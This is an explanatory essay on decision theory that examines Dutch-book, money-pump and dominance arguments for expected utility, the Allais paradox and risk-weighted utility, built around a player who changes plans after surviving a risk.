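# Dutch-book and dominance arguments for maximising expected utility, and the agent who changes plans after surviving a risk

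## Lotteries, plans and the axioms of expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk, where the results of each option depend on chance with known probabilities. According to the theory, a rational agent's preferences can be represented by giving each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and ranking options by their probability-weighted average utility. One way to defend this rule is with Dutch-book and dominance arguments, which are meant to show that an agent who ranks options differently can make a series of choices, each of which it approves of at the time, that leaves it worse off however chance turns out. The hardest case for both defenders and critics of the rule is an agent who makes a plan, survives a risk and then prefers a different plan. To judge the arguments, we first need an exact statement of what the theory requires.

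### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

An outcome is a description of how things end up that includes everything the agent cares about. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz considers someone who turns down a sure £1,000 for a gamble with a 99% chance of paying at least that much, and then wins nothing. If she minds the frustration, her outcome is £0 plus frustration, which differs from plain £0. But there has to be some limit to such distinctions because, as Gustafsson points out in *Money-Pump Arguments*, if theorists could divide outcomes as finely as they liked, every sequence of choices would be compatible with rationality.

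A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. A sure $3,000 counts as a lottery with all the probability on one outcome. Lotteries can also be mixed. The mixture αX + (1−α)Z leads to X with probability α and to Z otherwise. It is itself a lottery, because a 25% chance of an 80% chance of $4,000 is a 20% chance of $4,000. Decision theorists call this step the reduction of compound lotteries. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, warns that it equates lotteries that real agents may be unable or unwilling to equate. Schwarz lists it as a separate axiom, while most authors build it into the definition of a lottery.

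Preferences rank lotteries. X ≻ Y means that the agent strictly prefers X to Y, X ~ Y that it is indifferent between them, and X ≽ Y that it finds X at least as good as Y. Because the agent ranks only lotteries, it must treat two courses of action alike whenever they give the same outcomes the same probabilities. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that this assumption is far from mild and is usually built so deeply into the definitions that nobody calls it an axiom.

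### The four axioms

The theory follows from four conditions on the ranking.

- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both. The agent can compare any two lotteries. Indifference counts as a comparison; having no view does not.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then αX + (1−α)Z ≻ αY + (1−α)Z, for every lottery Z and every α strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing each of two lotteries with the same chance of the same third thing leaves the preference between them unchanged.
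- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there is some α strictly between 0 and 1 for which Y ~ αX + (1−α)Z. Some gamble between the best and the worst of the three is exactly as good as the middle one.

Independence is the controversial axiom. The LessWrong post motivates it with a host who will flip a fair coin on Saturday and asks a guest to bet in advance. A correct bet on heads pays $10,000, a correct bet on tails pays $100, and a wrong bet pays $1. There is also a 3% chance that urgent business will keep the host away, in which case there is no game and the guest probably gets a book as consolation. The guest should bet heads, because heads is the better bet if the flip takes place and the choice makes no difference if it doesn't. The size of the chance of cancellation should not matter. The cancelled game corresponds to Z in the axiom.

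Continuity rules out outcomes so terrible that the agent would refuse even the smallest chance of them. So someone who prefers $50 to $40 must also prefer $50 with a tiny risk of death today over a sure $40, provided the risk is small enough. Critics have called this absurd. The post's reply is that people who drive an extra mile to save $10 make this kind of trade.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

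The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the first axiomatic treatment of expected utility in an appendix to the 1947 edition of their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Oddly, as Mongin notes, that appendix had no explicit independence axiom; it emerged only gradually in the work of the post-war years. In its modern form, for a finite set of outcomes, the theorem runs as follows. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, which assigns a real number to each outcome o, such that for all lotteries X and Y:

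X ≽ Y if and only if Σ P_X(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ P_Y(o)·u(o)

Here P_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery X, and each sum is the expected utility of a lottery, EU for short.

To derive utilities from the axioms, we construct them. Completeness and transitivity guarantee a best and a worst outcome, to which we assign utilities 1 and 0 (if the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, a constant u will do). For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees a probability α at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with chance α of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. Independence makes this α unique, since a higher chance of the best outcome is always better, and we set the outcome's utility equal to α. For example, if the best outcome is $4,000, the worst is $0, and the agent is indifferent between a sure $3,000 and an 85% chance of $4,000, then u($3,000) =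 0.85. In any lottery, independence lets us replace each outcome with its equivalent gamble between best and worst, and reduction lets us combine these gambles into one overall chance of the best outcome. That chance equals Σ P(o)·u(o), so an agent who prefers a higher chance of the best outcome ranks lotteries by expected utility.

In the other direction, suppose that the agent already ranks lotteries by expected utility. Completeness and transitivity hold because numbers come in an order. Independence holds because expected utility is linear in the probabilities:

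EU(αX + (1−α)Z) = α·EU(X) + (1−α)·EU(Z)

When the agent compares a mixture of X and Z with the same mixture of Y and Z, the Z terms cancel. The positive factor α multiplies both remaining terms, so it cannot change which is larger. Continuity holds because, as α rises from 0 to 1, the expected utility of the mixture of X and Z passes through every value between that of Z and that of X.

The choice of 0 and 1 for the endpoints was arbitrary. If u represents the agent's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Utility is therefore fixed only up to scale and zero point, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The sign of an outcome's utility has no meaning, but the ratio between two differences in utility does, because it reflects which gambles the agent would accept.

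The mathematics of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is secure. Peterson's *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem* proves the existence of the utility function, its uniqueness and the converse in three parts. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, wrote out a proof in Isabelle/HOL, and Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote one in Lean 4. In both systems, a computer checks every step.

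But the theorem shows only that no utility function describes the preferences of an agent who violates an axiom. It doesn't show that violating an axiom is a fault, and it doesn't mention losses, bookmakers or exploitation. The French economist Maurice Allais made this objection early. On Mongin's reconstruction, Allais argued that a set of axioms can't settle whether a rational person maximises expected utility, because the same question then arises about the axioms. Defenders of the theory accept that they must justify the axioms. Schwarz is attracted to the answer that agents who violate them will make patently bad choices in certain problems with several stages, and Gustafsson tries to show this for the axioms one at a time.

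### Decision trees, plans and a game in two stages

A decision tree is the usual way to draw a problem with several stages. Squares mark the agent's choices, circles mark chance events, and every path through the tree ends in an outcome. A plan specifies what the agent will choose at every choice point it might reach. The LessWrong post compares a plan to a giant lookup table with an entry for each situation the agent could face. Once the agent has settled on a plan, the outcome depends only on chance, so each plan amounts to a lottery and the agent can rank plans as it ranks any other lotteries.

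In a simple example, a game begins with a random draw. With probability 75%, the game ends immediately and the player gets $0. With probability 25%, the player survives and chooses between two options. Safe pays $3,000 for certain. Risky gives an 80% chance of $4,000 and otherwise $0. The player knows all of this from the start and cares only about the money. The game has one choice point, so the player has two possible plans, to choose Safe or to choose Risky after surviving.

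| Option | After surviving the draw | As a plan, before the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | $3,000 for certain | 25% chance of $3,000 |
| Risky | 80% chance of $4,000 | 20% chance of $4,000 |

Risky has higher average winnings than Safe both before the draw ($800 against $750) and after it ($3,200 against $3,000). But expected utility theory does not require anyone to maximise average winnings. If u($0) = 0 and u($4,000) = 1, Risky has an expected utility of 0.8 once the player has survived, so a player for whom u($3,000) is 0.85 is right to take Safe.

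Now consider a player who finds, before the draw, that a 20% chance of $4,000 appeals to her more than a 25% chance of $3,000. She plans Risky. She survives the draw, looks at the sure $3,000, and strictly prefers Safe. No utility function fits her. Her preference after the draw requires u($3,000) > 0.8. Seen from the start, the plan to take Safe has expected utility 0.25 × u($3,000), and the plan to take Risky has 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. If u($3,000) is above 0.8, the first of these is above 0.2, and a maximiser would have planned Safe all along. The general relation, for any utility function, is:

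EU(plan Safe) − EU(plan Risky) = 0.25 × [EU(Safe) − EU(Risky)]

Both plans include the same 75% chance of $0, so it cancels when their expected utilities are compared. What remains is the difference in expected utility after the draw, multiplied by 0.25, which cannot change its sign. Making the player more risk-averse in the economist's sense, so that each further dollar adds less utility than the last, cannot reverse the preference either, because it raises u($3,000) relative to u($4,000) both before and after the draw.

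The player's preferences violate the independence axiom, with Safe as X, Risky as Y, a sure $0 as Z and α = 0.25. Some rival theories drop this axiom and allow her preferences. One of them is risk-weighted utility, which replaces the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome with a weight.

### Allais's pattern

The player's reversal is one form of a challenge to expected utility that Allais devised in 1952 and published in 1953. In his best-known example, the first choice is between 100 million francs for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million. Allais held that a very prudent person may take the certain 100 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of 500 million in the second.

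The pattern clashes with independence because the two choices differ only in what the person gets with 89% probability, whichever option they take: 100 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. The other 11% offers the same options both times, either 100 million for certain or a lottery with 10 chances in 11 of 500 million. By independence, the person should therefore choose the same way both times. Decision theorists call this the common-consequence form of the pattern.

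The game with Safe and Risky has the common-ratio form, in which both chances of winning in a pair of options are multiplied by the same factor. For example, multiplying by 0.25 turns a certain $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000 into a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Mongin reports that experimenters find clearly more violations with this form than with the other form. However, most studies use a sure thing in the first pair, which probably increases the number of violations.

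The amounts and probabilities in the game come from *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979). Kahneman and Tversky gave students and university staff hypothetical choices in Israeli pounds, when a typical family earned about 3,000 a month. Of 95 respondents, 80% preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% of the same people preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. More than half of the respondents gave a pair of answers that no utility function can fit.

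Kahneman and Tversky also described the two-stage game itself to 141 people, who had to choose before the first draw. Of these, 78% chose the 3,000, although most respondents had made the opposite choice between the same two lotteries without the stages. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people ignored the first stage because it was common to both options. Someone who reasons like that plans Safe and then takes Safe, so we should not conclude that most people would change plans. The player who does change plans is rarer and in one respect more careful. She works out what each plan amounts to overall, as reduction requires, but still reverses her preference after the draw. Mongin makes the related point that the experiments in general cannot by themselves distinguish a failure of independence from a failure of reduction.

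Allais was mainly making a claim about how a rational person would choose. Mongin's study of the 1952 Paris conference on risk, where Allais debated the economist Paul Samuelson and the statistician Leonard Savage, finds that hardly anyone there defended expected utility as a description of how people actually behave. They disagreed about what rationality requires. Allais gave two reasons why a rational person might depart from expected utility. First, a prudent person values certainty. Second, the chances within a lottery complement one another, so that an 11% chance of 100 million is worth something different when the remaining 89% also pays 100 million than when it pays nothing. The player in the two-stage game can use both reasons. Before the draw, neither plan offers certainty, and under both there is a 75% chance that the game ends at the draw and she wins nothing. Once she has survived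 the draw, that chance is gone and she can take $3,000 for certain.

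## Dutch books, money pumps and kinds of dominance

Allais's two reasons would be weaker if the player's reversal could lose her money whatever happened. Defenders of expected utility try to show that it can, using a method from an older argument about beliefs. In 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey argued that a person's credences, or degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, should obey the laws of probability. He remarked in passing that a cunning bettor could take money from anyone whose credences did not. Philosophers call a set of bets a Dutch book if each bet is acceptable at the agent's own odds but together they lose money in every case. The name was in print by 1955, though Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, finds little agreement about its origin.

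### A sure loss on the weather

Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it won't. A bookmaker sells two tickets, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If credence 0.6 makes a $1 ticket worth 60 cents to them, they will buy both at that price.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Rain ticket, price $0.60 | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
| No-rain ticket, price $0.60 | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
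| Both tickets | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

Exactly one ticket pays, so he spends $1.20 to collect $1. The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything about the weather. If both credences were 0.4, the bookmaker would buy the tickets instead, and the person would collect 80 cents for the pair and then pay out $1.

The general result is the Dutch book theorem. Let an agent's betting price for a proposition be the amount at which she will either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true. These prices obey the probability axioms if none is negative, every tautology has price 1, and the price of "P or Q" is the sum of the prices of P and Q whenever P and Q can't both be true. According to the theorem, if an agent's prices violate any of these axioms, some set of bets at those prices loses her money in every case. The proof is a recipe for each axiom:

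- If the price of a proposition is negative, say −n, the agent will pay someone n to take a ticket that costs its holder nothing and might pay $1.
- If the price t of a tautology is below 1, she will sell a ticket for t that is certain to cost her $1. If t is above 1, she will buy a ticket for t that is certain to pay only $1.
- If P and Q have prices p and q, and "P or Q" has a price r smaller than p + q, she will buy the separate tickets and sell the combined one. The payouts cancel whatever happens, and she is down p + q − r. If r is larger than p + q, the bookmaker reverses every purchase and sale.

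The weather example follows the third recipe, with r = 1. We can leave out the ticket on "rain or no rain" because whoever sells it for $1 always has to pay out $1.

The loss need not be the same in every case. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) describes Joachim, who is 60% confident that Sarah is an astrophysicist and a climate activist but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. He will buy a ticket that pays $1 if the first proposition is true for 60 cents, and sell a $1 ticket on the second for 30 cents. He loses 30 cents if she is both or if she isn't an astrophysicist, and $1.30 if she is an astrophysicist but not an activist.

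John Kemeny and R. Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955: if an agent's prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices loses money in every case. When prices are probabilities, the probability-weighted average gain from each bet is zero. The average gain from any finite set of bets is therefore also zero, so the total can't be negative in every case. The Dutch-book argument needs this converse. As Hájek points out, everyone who breaks a given rule will eventually die, but that is no reason to obey the rule, because everyone who obeys it will die too.

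"In every case" also needs a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who bets against the claim that nothing is both red and green all over. The bet is sure to lose, but the claim isn't a tautology, so an axiom about tautologies doesn't forbid the bet. Water is H₂O in every possible case, but Hájek thinks a rational person could be unsure that it is. He takes the Dutch book argument to concern losses the agent could in principle detect by reasoning alone.

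### From credences to prices, and from tickets to packages

The Dutch book theorem is about prices, so to reach a conclusion about beliefs we must assume that credences fix prices. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, calls this assumption Ramsey's Thesis. Suppose a ticket pays S if a proposition is true, and an agent has credence c in that proposition. The agent must buy the ticket if it costs less than c × S, must refuse it if it costs more, and may do either if it costs exactly c × S. Pettigrew grants for the sake of argument that the agent is risk-neutral and values money linearly.

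The philosopher Brian Hedden rejected the thesis in 2013. In his view, even an agent whose credences violate the axioms should weight each result of a bet by her credence in that result. A buyer who pays 60 cents for the rain ticket gains 40 cents if it rains and loses 60 cents if it doesn't. The person in the weather example gives each result weight 0.6, so he values the purchase at 0.6 × 40 − 0.6 × 60 = −12 cents and refuses it. This rule keeps him from paying more than 50 cents for either ticket, so the bookmaker can't sell him the pair at a profit.

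Hedden's rule also has odd results. Pettigrew imagines Dima, who has credence 0.01 in rain, and Esther, who has credence 0.99, while both have credence 0 in no rain. Neither gives any weight to losing, so under Hedden's rule both must pay up to £100 for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains. But surely Dima may refuse to pay £99 for a ticket she thinks has a 1% chance of paying out. No rule for turning credences into prices looks right for every set of credences that violates the axioms.

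Another assumption connects the prices of single bets to the price of a package. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, separates it from the rest of the argument. In the weather example, with V for the value of a thing to the agent, the argument needs two equalities:

V(rain ticket) + V(no-rain ticket) = V(both tickets) = V($1 for certain)

The second equality is hard to reject because both tickets together are a certain dollar. Armendt calls valuing the same thing in two ways at once "divided-mind inconsistency". The first equality is the package assumption, that a collection of bets is worth the sum of their separate values. Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that consistency does not require this. Someone may value each ticket at 60 cents on its own and the pair at $1. Once he holds the rain ticket, the other ticket adds only 40 cents, so he won't pay 60 cents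 for it.

People do value bets this way. Armendt describes a man with $2 who needs $1 for the bus but would rather take a $6 cab. He will risk $1 to win $6 if a die shows a six, and he would take the same bet on a five. But he won't take both, because if he loses both he has to walk. Such effects can also have sources other than money. Schwarz mentions an agent who has already made a large bet that she will buy no more bets today, and who may therefore refuse any ticket.

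Armendt replies that the cab example works only because dollars don't measure everything the man cares about, including the walk. If the tickets paid out in units of value, the example would no longer work. Armendt argues that anyone who still thinks two losses together are worse than their sum should already have objected to the assumption that acceptable odds stay the same when the stakes double. He admits that this doesn't prove the package assumption and that a package could still be worth more than its parts. Hájek also objects that theorists usually define units of value by axioms on preferences, and that those axioms already yield credences that obey the laws of probability, which would make the Dutch book unnecessary.

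A follower of Allais has a particular reason to reject the package assumption. Allais held that the chances within a lottery complement one another, and if they do, the values of separate bets can't simply be added up. Using the assumption against someone like the player in the two-stage game therefore requires further argument, even when payoffs are measured in units of value.

### Beliefs, preferences and a dispute over names

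Dutch book arguments constrain beliefs, while money pump arguments constrain preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a professor who has been offered contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000, to A; contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, to C; and A to B. The dean charges him $20 for each exchange, so after three exchanges he holds A again and has lost $60. The story involves no uncertainty, and the professor's credences can obey every law of probability. The fault, if there is one, lies in his cyclic preferences. Gustafsson defines a money-pump argument as one showing that otherwise rational agents who violate some requirement would, in some possible situation, pay for what they could have kept for free, even though they knew the whole decision problem in advance.

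Writers on decision theory disagree about whether "Dutch book" and "money pump" are interchangeable names. Those who think so point out that both arguments end in a guaranteed loss and have much the same structure, so that a money pump is a Dutch book whose bets involve no chance. They can also appeal to Ramsey, who described credences that break the laws of probability as a violation of the laws of preference. Others keep the names apart because the arguments have different assumptions and conclusions. Pettigrew (2020), in *Dutch Book Arguments*, uses that name for arguments about degrees of belief. Gustafsson treats Dutch-book arguments as a special case of money-pump arguments, those for the claim that credences should satisfy the laws of probability.

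The Dutch book theorem doesn't support the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but calling all such arguments Dutch books often leads people to cite it as if it did. The player who plans Risky and then takes Safe believes that she has a 25% chance of surviving the draw, that Risky would then win with probability 80%, and that the chance of both is 20%. Since 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, her credences are coherent. By the converse theorem, no finite set of bets at prices equal to those credences can guarantee her a loss. But her preferences still violate independence, and an argument against them must start from those preferences.

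The mistake can also make the reasoning circular. The Dutch book argument assumes that an agent finds a bet fair when its expected value, calculated from her credences, is zero. Someone who doubts that rational agents must maximise an expectation has no reason to accept this, so the argument can't convince her.

### Kinds of dominance

A Dutch book is bad because the person could have done better in every case by refusing the bets. Decision theorists describe this in terms of dominance. A state is a complete way for chance to turn out. One option strictly dominates another statewise if it gives a better outcome in every state, and weakly dominates it statewise if it gives at least as good an outcome in every state and a better one in at least one. Buying neither weather ticket strictly dominates buying both, because it leaves the person 20 cents better off in either weather.

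Weak dominance corresponds to what Hájek calls a semi-Dutch book, a set of bets that together never make money and, in at least one state, lose it. Suppose someone is certain of rain and pays $1 for the rain ticket. She breaks even if it rains and loses $1 if it doesn't, so refusing the ticket weakly dominates buying it. Hájek finds this less damaging than a full Dutch book, because she can consistently reply that she is certain the losing state won't occur.

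Stochastic dominance compares lotteries without matching them state by state. One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as high a probability of reaching that level, and for some level a higher one. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and X pays $10 on heads and $0 on tails, while Y pays $1 on heads and $11 on tails. Y stochastically dominates X but does not statewise dominate it, because X pays more on heads.

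| Chance of getting | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| at least $1 | 50% | 100% |
| at least $10 | 50% | 50% |
| at least $11 | 0% | 50% |

Y stochastically dominates X. But X pays $9 more than Y on heads, so Y does not dominate X statewise, even weakly. If X paid its $10 on tails instead, it would still be a 50% chance of $10 and a 50% chance of $0, but Y would pay $1 more in both states and so would dominate X statewise. Statewise dominance therefore depends on which outcome goes with which state, while stochastic dominance depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes.

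The two kinds of dominance can conflict for an agent only if her preferences are incomplete, meaning that she has no view about how some outcomes compare. Suppose that she can't rank a mountain holiday against a beach holiday, and that adding a dollar to either doesn't change this. A fair coin is tossed. One option gives her the mountains plus $1 on heads and the beach plus $1 on tails. The other gives her the beach on heads and the mountains on tails. The first option stochastically dominates the second, because it offers the same chances of slightly better outcomes. But however the coin lands, she has no preference between what the two options give her, so the second is certain not to leave her with something she likes less. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the stochastic verdict in such cases, which are known as opaque sweetening.

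A plan can also be worse in a much weaker sense, merely because the agent preferred another one beforehand. The player in the two-stage game is in this position when she abandons her plan and takes Safe.

| State | Probability | Plan Safe | Plan Risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draw ends the game | 75% | $0 | $0 |
| She survives, and Risky would win | 20% | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| She survives, and Risky would lose | 5% | $3,000 | $0 |

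Neither plan dominates the other statewise, because Risky pays more in the second state and Safe pays more in the third. Neither stochastically dominates the other, because Safe gives a higher chance of at least $3,000 (25% against 20%) and Risky gives a higher chance of $4,000 (20% against none). When she changes her mind, she gives up a plan that she preferred at the start, but she does not guarantee herself a loss. A critic would have to add something to the game to show that she faces a sure loss.

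### Being exploitable and choosing a dominated option

In a blog post, *A new (?) sort of Dutch Book argument*, Pettigrew stresses that being vulnerable to a sure loss is different from suffering one. Someone who chooses a dominated option has made a mistake, because another option was certain to serve his ends better. But someone whose attitudes would lead him to choose a dominated option in one situation may never face that situation. The same attitudes may serve him very well elsewhere, and people whose attitudes protect them from this sure loss may do worse in other ways.

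The weather example shows that little follows from exploitability alone. If the bookmaker bought the two tickets for 60 cents each instead of selling them, the same person would collect $1.20, pay out $1 and gain 20 cents whatever the weather. Hájek calls the corresponding argument for violating the probability axioms a "Czech Book" argument. He avoids its conclusion by assuming that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. People whose credences obey the axioms can then make sure gains too, for example by buying both tickets at 40 cents each, so the chance of a sure gain is no longer an advantage of violating the axioms.

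An agent can also be safe from Dutch books and still choose a dominated option. Hedden described credences of this kind, and Pettigrew found the dominated choice. There are three possible worlds, w1, w2 and w3. The agent has credence 0.7 in w1, 0 in "w2 or w3", 0.8 in "w1 or w2" and 0 in w3. She must choose between two options with the following utilities.

| | w1 | w2 | w3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 78 | 77 | 77 |
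| Option B | 74 | 74 | 75 |

Option A is better than option B in every world, but she chooses B. A gives the same utility in w2 and w3, so she calculates its value from her credences in w1 and in "w2 or w3", which gives 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6. B gives the same utility in w1 and w2, so she values it at 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2. Pettigrew proves that an agent who calculates in this way always ranks a dominating option above the one it dominates if and only if her credences are probabilities, or probabilities all multiplied by the same positive factor no greater than 1. Immunity to Dutch books should therefore not reassure her, because a Dutch book is only one way to choose a dominated option.

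Pettigrew thinks that to show the attitudes themselves are at fault, we need alternative attitudes that are certain to do better over the whole range of choices an agent might face. For credences, he finds these alternatives by averaging the gains over those choices. Suppose the person in the weather example is offered both tickets, each at a random price between $0 and $1, and buys a ticket whenever it costs less than his credence. With credences of 0.6 and 0.6, he gains 24 cents on average whether or not it rains, but with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 he would gain 25 cents. Under mild conditions on which choices are likely to come up, for any credences that violate the axioms there are credences that obey them and do better on average in every possible world. Pettigrew leaves open whether a similar argument can be made for preferences.

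## Why avoiding dominated options in a single choice does not require expected utility

Some agents violate independence, and so depart from expected utility, but never choose a dominated option in a single decision. The player who plans Risky and then takes Safe can be one of them. Hardly anyone defends choosing a dominated option, so if every agent who departed from expected utility had to choose one in some single decision, defenders of the theory would not need arguments about bookmakers or sequences of trades.

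### Weighting chances without violating dominance

One simple model of someone who is unusually cautious about chances replaces each outcome's probability p with a weight w(p) and adds up the weighted utilities. Several models from the 1970s did this, including Kahneman and Tversky's, but the method conflicts with dominance. Suppose that utility equals dollars and that w(p) = (p + p²)/2, so that w(1) = 1 and w(0.5) = 0.375. A coin toss that pays $101 on heads and $100 on tails is then worth 0.375 × 101 + 0.375 × 100, or about 75. The agent would rather have a sure $100, although the toss pays at least $100 however it lands. This happens because the weights on the two outcomes of the toss add up to only 0.75, while a certain outcome has a weight of 1.

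According to Abdellaoui's *A Genuine Rank-Dependent Generalization of the von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theorem* (2002), the economist John Quiggin solved this problem in 1982 by transforming cumulative probabilities, the probabilities of doing at least as well as a given outcome. Economists call the result rank-dependent utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak later defended the same formula, which she called risk-weighted expected utility, as a standard of rational choice.

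To see how it works, we first rewrite ordinary expected utility. List the outcomes of a lottery from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting an outcome at least as good as xᵢ. Then:

EU = u(x₁) + P₂·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + Pₙ·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The agent is sure to get at least the worst outcome, and each step up from there counts in proportion to the probability of getting that far. Risk-weighted utility applies a function r to those probabilities:

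REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The function r must be continuous and strictly increasing, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the rule is expected utility. If r(p) is below p for every probability between 0 and 1, the agent gives less weight than an expected-utility maximiser to any chance of beating the worst outcome. With r(p) = (p + p²)/2, the coin toss is now worth 100 + 0.375 × 1 = 100.375, which is more than the sure $100, as dominance requires.

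The rule respects stochastic dominance because r is strictly increasing. If Y stochastically dominates X, each step up has at least as much weight in Y as in X, and some step has more, so Y gets the higher value. The rule therefore respects statewise dominance too, because an option that is at least as good as its rival in every state, and better in some state with positive probability, stochastically dominates it.

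Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, shows the same thing by collecting the terms for each outcome. The utility of xᵢ then has the weight r(Pᵢ) − r(Pᵢ₊₁), where Pₙ₊₁ = 0. These weights are positive and add up to 1, so improving any possible outcome improves the lottery.

If r were not strictly increasing, an agent could be willing to choose a dominated option. Someone who follows maximin, the rule of judging options only by their worst outcome, in effect sets r(p) = 0 for every p below 1. This agent is indifferent between the sure $100 and the toss that pays $100 or $101, even though the toss can't pay less and might pay a dollar more. But dominance still allows extreme caution. Easwaran lets the values of r go to infinity to construct rules that give the worst outcome priority over all the others and still satisfy stochastic dominance.

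### Safe and Risky under risk-weighted utility

Suppose the player in the two-stage game has r(p) = (p + p²)/2 and a utility equal to her winnings in dollars. The worst outcome of each option has utility 0, except when she takes Safe after surviving the draw. Each option therefore has the value r(probability of winning) × prize.

| Option | After surviving the draw | As a plan, before the draw |
|---|---|---|
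| Safe | 1 × 3,000 = 3,000 | 0.15625 × 3,000 = 468.75 |
| Risky | 0.72 × 4,000 = 2,880 | 0.12 × 4,000 = 480 |

She prefers the plan to take Risky before the draw but prefers Safe after it. The prize for Risky is a third larger than the prize for Safe, which makes up for losing up to 25% of the weight she gives to winning. Before the draw, choosing Risky lowers her chance of winning from 25% to 20%, which reduces that weight by only 23.2%. After the draw, it lowers her chance from certainty to 80%, which reduces the weight by 28%. An expected-utility maximiser loses 20% of the weight in both cases, so their preference can't reverse.

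Each extra dollar adds the same utility for her, so diminishing marginal utility does not explain her caution. She violates independence, but neither plan dominates the other, and under the formula she never chooses a lottery when another available lottery dominates it.

The same r allows Allais's own pair of choices, though with a different utility function. If nothing has utility 0 and 100 million francs has utility 1, the agent takes the certain 100 million in the first choice when the utility of 500 million is below about 1.27, and takes the 10% chance of 500 million in the second when it is above 1.11. Any value in between leads the agent to make both choices. An expected-utility maximiser cannot make both, because the utility of 500 million would have to be both below and above 1.1.

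A risk-weighted agent also rejects the package assumption on which the Dutch-book argument relies. If the player has credence 0.5 in rain, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 37.5 cents to her, and so is a ticket on no rain, but the pair is worth $1. An agent with r(0.5) above 0.5 would pay more than 50 cents for either ticket alone, and buying both at those prices would guarantee a loss. Briggs (2015), in a review of *Risk and Rationality*, reports Buchak's answer that the rule does not imply that she should buy both, because a bet on no rain is worth less to her once she holds a bet on rain.

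Such an agent need give up only the independence axiom of von Neumann–Morgenstern theory. Abdellaoui proved that rank-dependent utility follows if we keep completeness, transitivity and continuity, and replace independence with stochastic dominance and a condition called probability trade-off consistency. An agent who meets this condition may judge that raising a chance from 99% to 100% matters more than raising one from 10% to 11%, or may judge otherwise, but the judgement must not depend on which lotteries we use to elicit it. Independence implies both replacement conditions but does not follow from them.

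Dominance alone permits even more rules than these. The economist Charles Manski accepts that any rule respecting weak and stochastic dominance should count as rational, and that expected utility has no special status among such rules. He reasons that a decision maker only wants to choose well from the options she actually faces. On that view, the player can't be criticised for choosing Safe just because she would have chosen differently from other options. Tarsney (2018) argues in *Exceeding Expectations* that with enough background uncertainty, many gambles that maximise expected value become stochastically dominant, so dominance may exclude more than it seems to. But the game as described has no background uncertainty.

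Buchak's defence is less permissive than Manski's, since it commits rational agents to a particular formula. She treats decision theory as an account of how to take effective means to one's ends. As Easwaran explains her view, this requires an improvement in any possible outcome to count in an option's favour, but it need not count in direct proportion to the outcome's probability. Two agents may agree on how good and how likely every outcome is, yet differ over how far a chance of something very good makes up for a risk of something bad. In *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak argues that rational agents may care about "global" properties of an option, such as the value of its worst possible outcome. According to Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, she still accepts that maximising expected utility is sufficient for rational preference.

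### The bet that may be cancelled

Defenders of independence can reply that a rule may avoid dominated lotteries and still be unreasonable. Benja Fallenstein's *Why you must maximize expected utility* argues for this without using a sequence of trades. It generalises from an example in which a guest should bet heads on a coin that the host may never flip.

Fallenstein compares the guest's reasoning to reasoning about evidence. If one result of an experiment would make a hypothesis more likely and the other would leave its probability unchanged, the hypothesis must already be more likely than we thought. Similarly, if one answer to a question would make an option more attractive and the other would make it no less attractive, the agent should already find it more attractive. Fallenstein regards independence as equivalent to this principle.

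The guest's bet doesn't separate expected utility theory from risk-weighted theory, because every risk-weighted agent also bets heads. Heads offers a much larger prize than tails at the same odds, so it stochastically dominates tails, even when both bets include the same small chance of the same consolation. To separate the two theories, we need options that don't dominate each other, such as Safe and Risky with a 75% chance of cancellation. Our intuitions about such choices are much less settled, which is why Allais's examples have lasted so long.

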